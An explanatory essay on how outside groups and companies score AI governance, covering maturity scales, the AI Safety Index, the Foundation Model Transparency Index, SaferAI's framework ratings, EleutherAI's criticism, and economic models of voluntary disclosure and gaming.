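# Publishing AI governance maturity scores: accountability, gaming and the evidence

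## What AI governance scores are and who publishes them

An AI governance score is a published number, grade or level that rates how well an organisation manages the risks of the AI it builds or uses. AI governance is the set of policies, roles, controls and checks for managing those risks. They set out, for example, who can halt a release, which tests must come before it, and what staff do when a system misbehaves. Several outside groups now score the large AI companies. One of the most widely reported scores is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition, published on 7 July 2026, gave nine companies letter grades, the highest of which was a C+.

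Anthropic got that C+, with 2.66 points on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It had seven outside experts grade the companies, using a file of evidence on each one.

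The evidence covered 37 indicators, each a question or criterion on which a scorer judges an organisation. Some require a lot of judgement, while others need only a yes or a no. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses yes-or-no indicators to check promises that companies had made to the US government. Its indicators include whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats and whether it restricts access to its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to the staff who need them. Four of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will identify, measure and limit severe risks from their most capable models. An index combines a set of indicators into scores that compare organisations, and most indexes are repeated over time. A dashboard is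 a public page, updated over time, that displays scores, test results or feedback.

The usual reason for publishing a score is accountability, which means that an organisation must explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. A grade helps others judge the organisation, but it doesn't force the organisation to explain itself, and any consequences have to come from customers, employees, investors or legislators who care about the grade. The usual worry is gaming, which means raising a score without improving what it should measure. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less useful as a measure once people are rewarded for meeting it, and gaming is one way this happens. Both affect a score's validity, the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure.

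### What a maturity level means

Some governance scores are maturity levels, which are steps on an ordered scale of how developed an organisation's governance is. Most scales have five steps, from ad hoc to continuously improved, though the number varies. The *RAI Maturity Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI), a catalogue entry from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists a four-stage scale from Boston Consulting Group and one from IBM with silver, gold and platinum levels.

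The steps on a maturity scale can describe how an organisation responds to incidents, such as a customer-service chatbot showing people each other's account details. *Alignment of Cybersecurity Incident Prioritisation with Incident Response Management Maturity Capabilities* (2024) maps six security maturity models onto a common five-step scale.

1. Ad hoc: whoever notices the leak improvises.
2. Reactive: a basic process exists, but nobody has fully documented it and people follow it unevenly, so the outcome depends on who is on shift.
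3. Repeatable: a written procedure exists and every department follows the same one.
4. Proactive: the organisation also monitors whether the procedure works, for instance by timing the gap between the first complaint and the shutdown.
5. Optimised: the organisation feeds what it learns from each incident back into the procedure.

Level names mean different things in different models. In the same comparison, "defined" corresponds to step 2 in the European cybersecurity agency's model, step 3 in the US defence department's and step 4 in two others. A company that announces it has reached the "defined" level tells the public very little unless it also names the scale.

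Scales made for AI follow the same pattern with different content. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024) uses the levels initial, assessing, determined, managed and optimized. On security, an organisation at level 3 extends its existing policies to cover AI incidents as they come up, and one at level 4 has a clear response plan specifically for AI incidents. Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Maturity Model*, built a scale for use inside companies such as their employer, Microsoft. At the lowest level of its monitoring dimension, teams rely on user reports that may not be reviewed systematically. At the highest, they have plans for failures, such as shutting down or replacing a component. Vorvoreanu and colleagues also warn that the steps are unequal, because leaving the lower levels often means creating a process from nothing,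 whereas a later step may only formalise what teams already do.

A maturity level can rise because the paperwork improved. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review of security research, therefore recommends pairing any maturity instrument with an independent measure of outcomes. By the review's argument, a level that correlates with nothing observable reflects documentation, not the organisation's ability to cope with an incident. For the chatbot, the outcome measure might be how many customers saw the wrong account before someone shut it down.

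### Who scores, what they score and who sees it

Arguments about governance scores often run these matters together, and a fair criticism of one kind of score can miss another entirely.

A score or report that an organisation produces about itself is a self-assessment. The roadmap from GSMA (2024), the trade association of mobile operators, is a typical tool for making one. The operator marks each practice on a list, such as processes for identifying AI risks, as none, foundational, evolving, performing or advanced, and the form has no check on generous marking. A third-party audit is an examination by an outside body with access to evidence that the public does not have. Campaign groups and academics are independent of the company too, but they mostly see what it chooses to show. Governments have sometimes written the criteria and left the scoring to others. Wang and colleagues point out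 that the White House secured voluntary commitments from companies in 2023 and 2024 but set up no mechanism to monitor whether they kept them.

Scorers that are independent of the company may not be neutral either. The Future of Life Institute has long pushed for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a review panel that includes prominent researchers and advocates with significant concerns about advanced AI.

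AI governance scores may measure documents, practices or the behaviour of a model. Documents are the easiest to obtain. Practices are what people in the organisation do, and outsiders rarely see them directly, so most public scores infer practices from documents. This can overstate or understate what a company does. Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero on an indicator when they found no sufficient public documentation from the company, but the company might still have done what it promised. For example, it might not disclose how it guards its model weights because it guards them carefully.

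Scoring governance also differs from testing a model. A tester runs the model on prompts or tasks and records what comes out. The result applies to that version of the model, and someone else with access can repeat the test. A governance score covers whether the organisation behind the model runs such tests, who reads the results, and whether a bad result can delay a launch. A company can do well on one and poorly on the other. In the July 2026 grades, the Future of Life Institute said Alibaba Cloud had done better than reviewers expected on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. But the company had published no safety framework and received a D- in that domain. The index combines both kinds of evidence into one overall grade, which is easy to report but hides such differences.

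Scores also differ in who sees them. A board might see a maturity level that customers don't, a regulator might receive a report in confidence, or a grade might be public. Organisations can also publish stakeholder feedback, meaning complaints, reviews, flaw reports and comments from users, staff, outside researchers and affected people. Feedback need not include a score, and it can reveal problems that nobody thought to create an indicator for.

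### How scoring reached AI companies

Maturity scales come from software engineering. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) created the Capability Maturity Model around 1990 to rate how disciplined an organisation's software process was, and later produced successors for general process improvement and for security. *CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework To Help Organizations Realize AI's Promise* announces a five-level model for adopting AI. Its developers reviewed more than 100 existing AI maturity efforts. The model is meant to help organisations get value from AI, and risk and governance make up only one of its eight dimensions.

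Public rankings of technology companies, by contrast, began in human rights campaigning. In 2015 the research group Ranking Digital Rights published its first index of internet and telecommunications companies, based on what they disclosed about their policies on free expression and privacy. Outside researchers scored the policies against fixed indicators and published the results for each named company. Most later indexes of AI companies work roughly this way.

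In the autumn of 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six AI companies in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. On 27 October, days before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government had released a list of 42 best practices for developers of the most capable models, and the six companies had published their safety policies the same day at its request. The team of 15 compared the policies with the list, gave each company 0, 1 or 2 points per practice, for a maximum of 84, and converted the totals to percentages. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

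The item-by-item results are more useful than the ranking. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which led the team to suspect that the government had worded it too vaguely. On incident response, again, none of the companies' published policies met the government's request to prepare for worst-case misuse, including by rapidly rolling back or withdrawing a model.

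*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), published that October, scored ten developers on how much they disclosed about building and deploying their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie products such as chatbots. It has 100 indicators, and the average score in the first edition was 37. For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers contacted 19 developers, and 14 reported on their own practices against the indicators. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), appeared in December 2025. The scores cover only transparency, so a developer that openly describes weak safeguards can outscore one that keeps strong safeguards secret.

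The AI Safety Index began in November 2024 with six companies, and its fourth edition came out in July 2026. It covers much more than disclosure. Reviewers grade companies in six domains, including current harms and existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's.

Companies also report on themselves. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* includes a case study of the safeguards around its image-generating models, from training and testing to filtering and monitoring. Such reports have no common scale, so they are hard to compare across companies. The table lists the main public sources, including two one-off studies of AI companies that people still cite and a survey that names no organisation.

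| Scorer | What it scores | Scale | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, through outside reviewers | Nine AI companies' policies, disclosures and conduct, with some model test results | A+ to F | Twice a year |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | What developers disclose about their models | 0 to 100 | Yearly |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies' public evidence of keeping White House commitments | 0 to 100%, from 30 yes-or-no indicators | Once, on evidence to the end of 2024 |
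| Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | Six companies' policies against 42 UK government practices | 0 to 100%, with letters A to F | Once, in 2023 |
| Reuel and colleagues | 1,000 organisations' answers about their own governance, in aggregate only | Five levels | Once, in early 2024 |
| Microsoft, on itself | Its own governance and safeguards, in prose and case studies | No score | Yearly |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, each on itself | Safety frameworks: planned tests, thresholds and responses | No score | Irregular revisions |

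### Publication is a separate choice

Most organisations that use a maturity model keep the result to themselves. An exact count is hard to get because private assessments leave no public trace, but the tools suit private use and their makers often recommend it. Vorvoreanu and colleagues want teams to use their model as a map and never to punish anyone, and they advise against calculating an overall score. GSMA offers its roadmap so that operators can find their own weak spots. Carnegie Mellon University says several Fortune 500 companies piloted its new model. Its announcement names one participant, a Bosch subsidiary whose head of AI praises the exercise, but doesn't give any participant's maturity level.

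Even large surveys can leave out results for individual organisations. Reuel and colleagues surveyed senior executives anonymously and reported averages by region and industry. These averages show how executives in a sector rate their firms' maturity, but not how any particular firm scored. Anonymity probably made the answers franker, but it also prevents outsiders from holding a firm to its executive's answers.

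Some proposals would turn a private assessment into a public signal. CSIRO suggests that maturity results could support a certificate of an organisation's responsible AI capability. A published certificate would give the people completing the assessment more reason to inflate their answers than they have when the results stay private.

People disagree about whether publishing scores does any good. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure", and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting internal discussions. Five of the nine companies had completed it, which Tegmark took as a sign that they care. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues hoped that comparison would start a "race to the top", and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* credits the index and other interventions with improving disclosure. But Mistral objected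 to Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that, like Mistral, release their model weights openly. A more general objection is that companies will learn to produce whatever documents earn points. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* conjectures that major companies try to avoid particularly low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Wang and colleagues argue that scoring companies on their own disclosures is fairer, because each company then controls its score by deciding what to publish. A sceptic would say that this control also lets companies game their scores.

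## How the scores are calculated

How easily a company can game a score depends on how the scorer turns evidence into a number. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton count yes-or-no disclosures for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, marks the text of the companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts for grades. The three also treat missing information differently, which matters because companies leave so much undisclosed.

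### Counting disclosures

Each of the Foundation Model Transparency Index's 100 indicators is worth one point, with no partial credit. In the 2025 edition, 34 of them concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens once people use it. A topic's weight is therefore the number of indicators the researchers wrote for it. For example, a company can earn up to 12 points for how it acquires its data and one for its whistleblower policy.

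For the first edition, the researchers searched for what each company had published by 15 September 2023. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, recording a source and a justification for each score. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that they agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 decisions and settled the other 148 by discussion. This suggests that the criteria were fairly clear, but it does not show that they measured the right thing. The companies then had two weeks to object, and eight of the ten did. On average, each of the eight contested 8.75 scores and gained 1.25 points.

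In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to write their own reports, with an answer for each indicator. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives three reasons: a search can miss information, scorers have to guess what vague documents mean, and searching takes a lot of work. Companies could also include facts they had never published, which the researchers then made public. Several weeks of emails and video calls replaced the two-week rebuttal.

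By 2025 fewer companies were willing to do this. The researchers contacted 23, and seven wrote reports. The researchers compiled reports on six others, with an AI agent searching alongside them. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, on average the agent found information that the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the team had found on 8. After seeing their draft scores, the 13 companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators each. The average score rose by 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average of 40.69.

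The score partly measures how hard a company works on its answers. Reports written by companies scored about twice as high as reports compiled by the researchers. Some of that gap probably reflects which companies volunteered to write reports. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or downloadable weights, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. The volunteers were therefore already more open, but by less than the overall scores suggest.

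A developer gets no point for an indicator if it discloses nothing, but it generally gets the point if it states that it doesn't do what the indicator covers. For example, a developer with no way for users to send feedback could have scored on the 2023 feedback indicator by saying so. Such disclosures can change averages substantially. Between the first two editions, the average score on data labour (the people paid to create or label training data) rose from 17% to 50%. Much of the rise came from companies that disclosed they used no outside data workers. Without these three companies, the 2024 average was 36%.

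A company that refuses to disclose something doesn't get the point, even if it gives a reason. Google said in 2025 that publishing the amount of computing used in training could expose trade secrets. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, got the point for that figure.

This rule is defensible for a transparency index, since it is informative to learn that a company has no feedback channel. But a company can gain a point just by adding a sentence to a document.

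### Marking the text of safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's method to twelve companies' frameworks. It uses 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped into four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Each criterion has a weight and receives a percentage score. For all 780 combinations of company and criterion, the researchers published the score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

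The criterion on having an executive in charge of risk shows how partial credit works. Anthropic got 75% for describing a similar position in detail. Three companies got 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it. The median was 0%, because most frameworks had nothing on the subject. Here too, a framework that omits the subject gets no credit, but a company that admitted having no risk officer would presumably get none either, since the criteria describe what a company ought to commit to.

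The evidence is narrower than in the transparency index. If a company has a risk officer but its framework never mentions one, there is no passage to quote. A more worrying problem, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that companies may not do what they have committed to in writing. The researchers also acknowledge that they score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. A company could raise its score by pasting in the suggested improvements, although it would then have made a public promise that others could hold it to.

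Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. To check whether the standard was impossible to meet, the team calculated that a company matching the best mark any of the twelve had earned on each criterion would score 54%. By dimension, it would score 75% for governance, 54% for treatment, 47% for identification and 39% for analysis. These figures average 53.75%, so the dimensions seem to count about equally in the total.

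This design is the easiest of the three to check because it publishes the quotation and the reason for each mark. An outsider who thinks a mark is wrong can read both and challenge that specific mark.

### Averaging expert judgement

The AI Safety Index organises evidence under 37 indicators but does not add them up. The Future of Life Institute drew on public material up to 3 June 2026, including research papers, model documentation and test results, and on companies' answers to an optional survey about matters such as whistleblower protection and outside testing. Within each domain, each reviewer decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute then averaged their grades.

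There is no fixed rule for grading a company that hasn't published a document. Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and DeepSeek had all published no safety framework, but for that domain the Future of Life Institute gave the first two a D- and DeepSeek an F. The institute explains that the three companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, so reviewers evidently looked beyond the missing document. That may well be sensible, but it means a company can't work out in advance how publishing nothing will affect its grade.

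Reviewers' discretion makes the index harder to game, because no sentence a company publishes guarantees it a point, but it also makes the grades harder to check. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, which may help reviewers to be frank about powerful companies. It also means readers can't tell how much the reviewers agreed. A published average of 2.0, or a C, could come from seven reviewers who all gave a C, or from three As, one C and three Fs.

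The institute appears to round overall scores down to a letter grade. OpenAI's 2.28 became a C because a C+ starts at 2.3, and Anthropic's 2.66 fell 0.04 short of a B-. A simple average of Anthropic's six published domain letters gives 2.55, not 2.66. That gap is about what one would expect if the institute weighted the domains equally and averaged their unrounded scores. If the domains are weighted equally, the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

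### From domain levels to one published level

The rule for combining domain scores can affect the overall score more than the evidence does. For example, on a scale of 1 to 5, a scorer might rate a hypothetical company at level 4 for policies, testing and staff training, but level 1 for incident response. The table shows three ways of combining those levels into one overall level.

| Rule | Calculation | Score | Published level, rounded down | Gain from raising incident response to 2 | Gain from raising testing to 5 |
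|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | (4 + 4 + 4 + 1) ÷ 4 | 3.25 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Half the weight on incident response, the rest shared equally | (1 × 1/2) + 3 × (4 × 1/6) | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Lowest domain sets the level | Lowest of 4, 4, 4 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The company can truthfully announce level 3, level 2 or level 1 for the same governance practices. On the five-step incident scale described earlier, level 3 means that every department follows a written procedure, while level 1 means that there is no procedure.

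The last two columns matter more for companies' behaviour. Under a simple average, the company gains as much by refining its testing as by writing its first incident plan, so it will probably do whichever is cheaper. Under the lowest-domain rule, only the incident plan raises its score. That suits risks where one weakness can make the other safeguards ineffective. But the rule is crude. A company scoring 4, 4, 4 and 1 gets the same level as one scoring 1 in every domain, and a single marking error can drag down the overall result.

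Averaging also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although Vorvoreanu and colleagues warn about unequal steps.

Real grades also change with the method used to combine the domains. Anthropic's lowest domain grade in July 2026 was a D+ for existential safety. Calculated from the published letter grades, its overall grade is a C+ under a simple average, a C if existential safety carries half the weight, and a D+ if the overall grade equals the lowest domain grade. Under that last rule, OpenAI would also get a D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six companies would fail.

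### The same companies on different indexes

If several indexes measured the same quality well, they would put companies in roughly the same order. The table lists the results for companies that appear in more than one index, and it includes Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues' comparison of company policies with the UK government's list of best practices.

| Company | Foundation Model Transparency Index, October 2023 (out of 100) | Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, autumn 2023 | Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) |
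|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 82% | 46 | 2.66 |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | 40 | 75% | 41 | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 74% | 35 | 2.28 |
| Meta | 54 | 48% | 31 | 1.32 |
| Amazon | 12 | 58% | 39 | not scored |
| DeepSeek | not scored | not scored | 32 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba | not scored | not scored | 26 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | not scored | not scored | 18 | 0.33 |
| xAI | not scored | not scored | 14 | 0.65 |

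(One passage of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.)

The two columns from autumn 2023 rank the five companies very differently. Meta came first on transparency and last on safety policy. The rank correlation is -0.4, on a scale from 1 (the same order) to -1 (the reverse order). The scorers worked within weeks of each other, so timing can't explain the difference, but subject matter can. Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 model and documented the energy and carbon emissions of its training, and it got 14 of the 32 points for what goes into a model, while Anthropic got 5. Those facts had little bearing on whether a company's safety policy met the government's list.

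The rank correlation between the two later columns is much higher, at about 0.79 across eight companies. With so few companies, a change in one company's rank can shift either correlation a good deal. I would also expect some agreement even if the scores were poor, because the two indexes overlap. Ten of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index concern information sharing, and the 2025 transparency indicators include risk thresholds and whistleblower protection. Both sets of scorers also read many of the same company documents.

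DeepSeek's rank differs the most between transparency, where it came fourth of the eight companies, ahead of Meta, and safety, where it came seventh. It had released its model's weights and satisfied 44% of the indicators on computing power, the third-best result of any company. But it got none of the points for monitoring its model after release, and the safety panel failed it in four of six domains. xAI ranked higher on safety, where it came sixth, than on transparency, where it came last. It had disclosed nothing that counted toward its score about how it acquired its training data, but it had a safety framework, which earned a D.

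SaferAI's ratings also put Anthropic first, but its score looks much lower. Stelling and colleagues gave its framework 34%, the best of the twelve results, while the AI Safety Index panel gave Anthropic a B- for safety frameworks. Anthropic had updated the document in between, so the two groups may have read different versions. But most of the difference probably comes from the standard SaferAI uses, which compares companies with industries that have managed deadly risks for decades.

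A ranking also depends on which companies it includes. IBM, Writer and the Israeli company AI21 Labs took the top three places in the 2025 transparency index, with scores of 95, 72 and 66, but the AI Safety Index covers none of them.

### EleutherAI's objections to the transparency index

The most detailed criticism of any of these methods appeared in the same month as the first transparency index. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert and three colleagues (2023) argued that the index really measured how well companies document a commercial product. The critics had a stake because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the ten models in the index, or belonged to institutions that had. EleutherAI, a research group that releases its own language models openly, hosts a corrected version of the paper.

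BigScience, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face, developed BLOOM-Z and released its weights and training data. Fortune (2023) reported its score as 53, just behind Meta's Llama 2 at 54 and only slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 48, even though OpenAI had kept GPT-4's weights and most training details secret. The critics thought that result absurd. They rescored BLOOM-Z themselves and gave it 85.

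Part of the difference came from what the critics considered factual errors. The index gave BLOOM-Z no point for disclosing who owned the computers that trained it. EleutherAI said the answer was in the model's research paper, linked at the top of its documentation. The critics also counted at least seven points wrongly withheld because the researchers overlooked the model's licence, which sets out what users may and may not do. The AI agent's results in 2025 show that careful researchers can miss relevant documents on a dozen indicators per company, which makes this kind of complaint more believable.

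The critics made mistakes too. Lambert's version stated that BLOOM-Z had lost points for not disclosing its data workers' wages and locations, but the index's table gives it both points. It also did not acknowledge that the index awarded a point for open weights. EleutherAI's version drops the first claim and includes an apology for the omission, and the rescored total fell from 87 to 85.

The critics also objected that more than ten of the questions made no sense for a research project. One was what fraction of the applications built on a model belonged to each market sector, but people can download BLOOM-Z and use it without telling anyone. Tracking them would be technically difficult and a breach of trust. Another question required a summary of government inquiries, and a developer that had received none got zero unless it said so. Energy use was also scored, but developers who rent computers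 may not know how much they used.

EleutherAI also argued that the index gave more credit for written documentation than for openness. By its count, releasing weights and training data, which lets outsiders check a developer's other claims, was worth 3 points out of 100. A developer that prioritized openness could score as low as 30 for its model, while a company could earn points for describing the harms its model might cause. EleutherAI compared this to a gun maker handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries, which may be good practice but doesn't make the gun maker more transparent.

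If documents earn points, a company can hire people to write them, which small research groups can't do. EleutherAI therefore called the index "mostly pay-to-win" and expected it to favour large, established companies.

### The researchers' replies and the 2025 redesign

The index's researchers answered some of this in correspondence, which EleutherAI quotes. They said that releasing a model's weights helps a developer on six indicators, including a change log and a policy for retiring old versions. EleutherAI replied that GPT-4 had earned five of the six even though OpenAI hadn't released its weights. On inapplicable questions, the researchers said a developer would get the point for stating that it doesn't store or sell user data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect a research team to disclaim everything someone might later ask about.

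*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* takes a deliberately broad view of transparency that includes a model's use and effects, so a model with open weights can still lose points if its developer discloses little about either. Openness counted heavily where it was most relevant. BLOOM-Z got 21 of the 32 points for what goes into a model, the highest of the ten models, while GPT-4 got 7. The paper notes that BLOOM-Z was built from an earlier model, BLOOM, and that some of BLOOM's documentation didn't cover the data added later. That would justify some of the missing points, but it doesn't settle who owned the computers.

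For the second edition, the researchers kept the same 100 indicators but let developers write their own reports. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the highest score, 85, went to StarCoder, an openly released model from the BigCode collaboration, Hugging Face and ServiceNow. It got every point for what goes into a model. An open project could therefore do very well on questions that EleutherAI considered biased against such projects, once someone answered them. Some open developers still lost points on safeguards because they never stated that they had applied none.

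In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 55 of the 100 indicators were new, 36 were changed, split or merged versions of old ones, and 9 stayed the same. The researchers attribute the changes to lessons from earlier editions, conversations with companies and developments in the field. Lambert was among the outside experts who reviewed the new indicators.

Several of EleutherAI's complaints no longer apply, or apply less:

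- A developer that lacks a fact because a supplier holds it, such as the energy used by rented computers, can now get the point by saying so and naming the supplier.
- Several usage questions now cover only the channels for which a developer has usage data, and the question about government inquiries is gone.
- Vague descriptions earn less. A developer used to get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, and now has to list the ones it specifically trained the model for.
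- To get a point for a reproducible evaluation, a developer has to publish the code and prompts.

The scoring only partly addresses the objection about openness. Developers still get one point for releasing the model's weights, and one point each for giving a third party access to the training data, describing the data well enough to replicate it, and releasing the training code. But Writer scored 72 in 2025 without releasing its model's weights, while Alibaba released its weights and scored 26. The scoring also still includes a question about tools for detecting AI-generated content, although EleutherAI had argued that no reliable tool existed for text and that the question would encourage developers to oversell bad ones.

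Companies still score zero for not answering, and answering can still mean writing up to 100 responses. One company told the researchers in 2025 that its team was too busy. But Google, Amazon and Meta have far more staff than Writer or AI21 Labs and scored far lower, so the prediction that large companies would win has not come true so far. Willingness to answer seems to matter more than headcount, at least among companies that can spare a few people for a month.

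IBM's score of 95 is the best example for both supporters and critics of publishing scores. Almost every one of its answers copies the format of the sample answers the researchers sent out, as one would expect if the company were writing to raise its score. But the answers also contain facts that most of its competitors keep secret, including an estimate that its Granite model cost $10 million to build.

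## Theory: why publication could help or backfire

A company can try to raise its score and still inform the public, as IBM did with its answers to the transparency index. Economists have models of both effects. One explains why organisations voluntarily reveal unflattering facts, and another explains why rewarding one kind of work can reduce another. Both make definite predictions about AI companies, although neither is specific to them.

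### Four ways a published score could improve governance

The most familiar argument for publication is about reputation. Customers, job applicants or investors see a company's low score, and some of them choose other companies. The company notices the loss, attributes it to the score, and improves the practices that the score covers.

Publication can fail to improve practice at every step. For example, a hospital purchasing manager choosing a chatbot supplier may never see the index, may not know what a D+ means for a hospital, or may care more about price. If the hospital does reject a supplier over its score, the supplier has to find out why. Improving the practice then has to be the easiest way to raise the score, which it often isn't.

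Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, studied eight major transparency policies and argued that disclosure works only when it becomes part of the everyday decisions of both the people who use the information and the organisations that disclose it. By that standard, a news story twice a year is weak, while a question on every hospital's purchasing form would be much stronger. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, looked at eighteen policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators.

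Companies can learn from their peers without outside pressure. A company that handles incidents badly can read how a competitor handles them and copy the procedure. This works only if the company lacks knowledge, rather than money or will, and the published material is detailed enough to copy. A company might learn how to withdraw a faulty model from a quotation of another company's safety framework, with a comment on what it leaves out, but not from a letter grade.

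A published comparison can also show that a practice is feasible. Once one company commits to hiring outside auditors, others find it harder to call the idea impractical, and employees who favor it can show their boss a precedent. This holds only if the first company keeps its commitment and the others face similar costs. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best mark on every criterion would score 54%. That score is limited evidence of feasibility because it combines commitments from different companies, so it can't show that any one company could afford them all.

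Finally, regulators can use scores to find practices that the whole industry lacks or companies that need a closer look. They need staff to read the scores and legal powers to act on them. Some of those powers now exist. As Stelling and colleagues describe, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, although nobody yet knows what will count as a violation.

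Research on environmental disclosure gives some reason to expect more from regulators than from reputation. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, which draws on case studies of rules that force polluters to reveal information, found that these rules often failed to change behaviour. The most promising ones worked through legal mechanisms rather than persuasion or economic pressure. AI companies may be more sensitive to reputation than factories are, because they compete for a small pool of researchers who can easily move. That is a guess, though, and the environmental result should lower confidence in reputational pressure on its own.

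### Why silence can be bad news

All four routes depend on information that the companies hold. In 1981 two economists showed why companies might give it up voluntarily.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. Buyers know the seller has counted the apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller writes "at least six" on the label, buyers conclude the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, they conclude the box is empty. The seller foresees this and writes the true number.

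Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal any of several facts about a product but may not misreport them. Buyers respond with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism" and assume that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

Suppose five firms have governance of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Readers know these five levels but not which firm has which, and they value each firm at the quality they expect it to have. Any firm can prove its quality at no cost.

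Suppose five firms are numbered by their quality, from 1 to 5. If all stayed silent, readers would expect a quality of 3 from each, so firms 4 and 5 disclose to show they are better. The average among the silent firms falls to 2, so firm 3 discloses. The average then falls to 1.5, so firm 2 discloses too. Readers can now infer that the remaining silent firm is firm 1, so disclosing would make no difference to it. Economists call this process unravelling.

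Now suppose disclosure costs each firm 0.7, for staff time, legal review and perhaps a lost trade secret. Firms 4 and 5 still disclose. So does firm 3, because it is left with 2.3, more than the 2 it would get by staying silent alongside firms 1 and 2. But firm 2 would be left with only 1.3 if it disclosed, less than the 1.5 it can get by staying silent with firm 1. Firms 1 and 2 therefore stay silent, and readers can't tell them apart.

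That isn't the only stable outcome. If readers assume that any silent firm has a quality of 1, firm 2 gets 1 from silence and 1.3 from disclosure, so it discloses and the readers' assumption is correct. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves a general version of this. A cost prevents unravelling only if it is so high that some firm would rather let readers assume the worst than disclose. Below that level, full and partial disclosure may both be possible. In the five-firm example, the cost would have to exceed 1 for firm 2 to prefer silence whatever readers believed.

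How a scorer treats undisclosed items can therefore matter as much as the cost of disclosing them. The transparency index gives such items zero points, which amounts to assuming the worst. If readers assume the same, firm 2 discloses even though doing so still costs it 0.7.

### When companies can stay silent safely

The result holds only for statements that someone can check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which is easy to verify, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. A company's claim that a named laboratory tested its model before release is more like the diamond's weight, while its claim to take safety seriously is closer to the boast, as is much of what companies publish about their governance. The difficulty of checking such claims probably weakens the argument as applied to AI companies more than the cost of disclosure does.

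When buyers can't check quality, Grossman's solution is a warranty against something they can observe. Few buyers can judge how well a car is built, for example, but they all notice when it breaks down. An AI company could likewise promise to compensate every customer whose account details its chatbot reveals to a stranger. The promise would cost a careless company more than a careful one, so readers could learn something from which companies were willing to make it.

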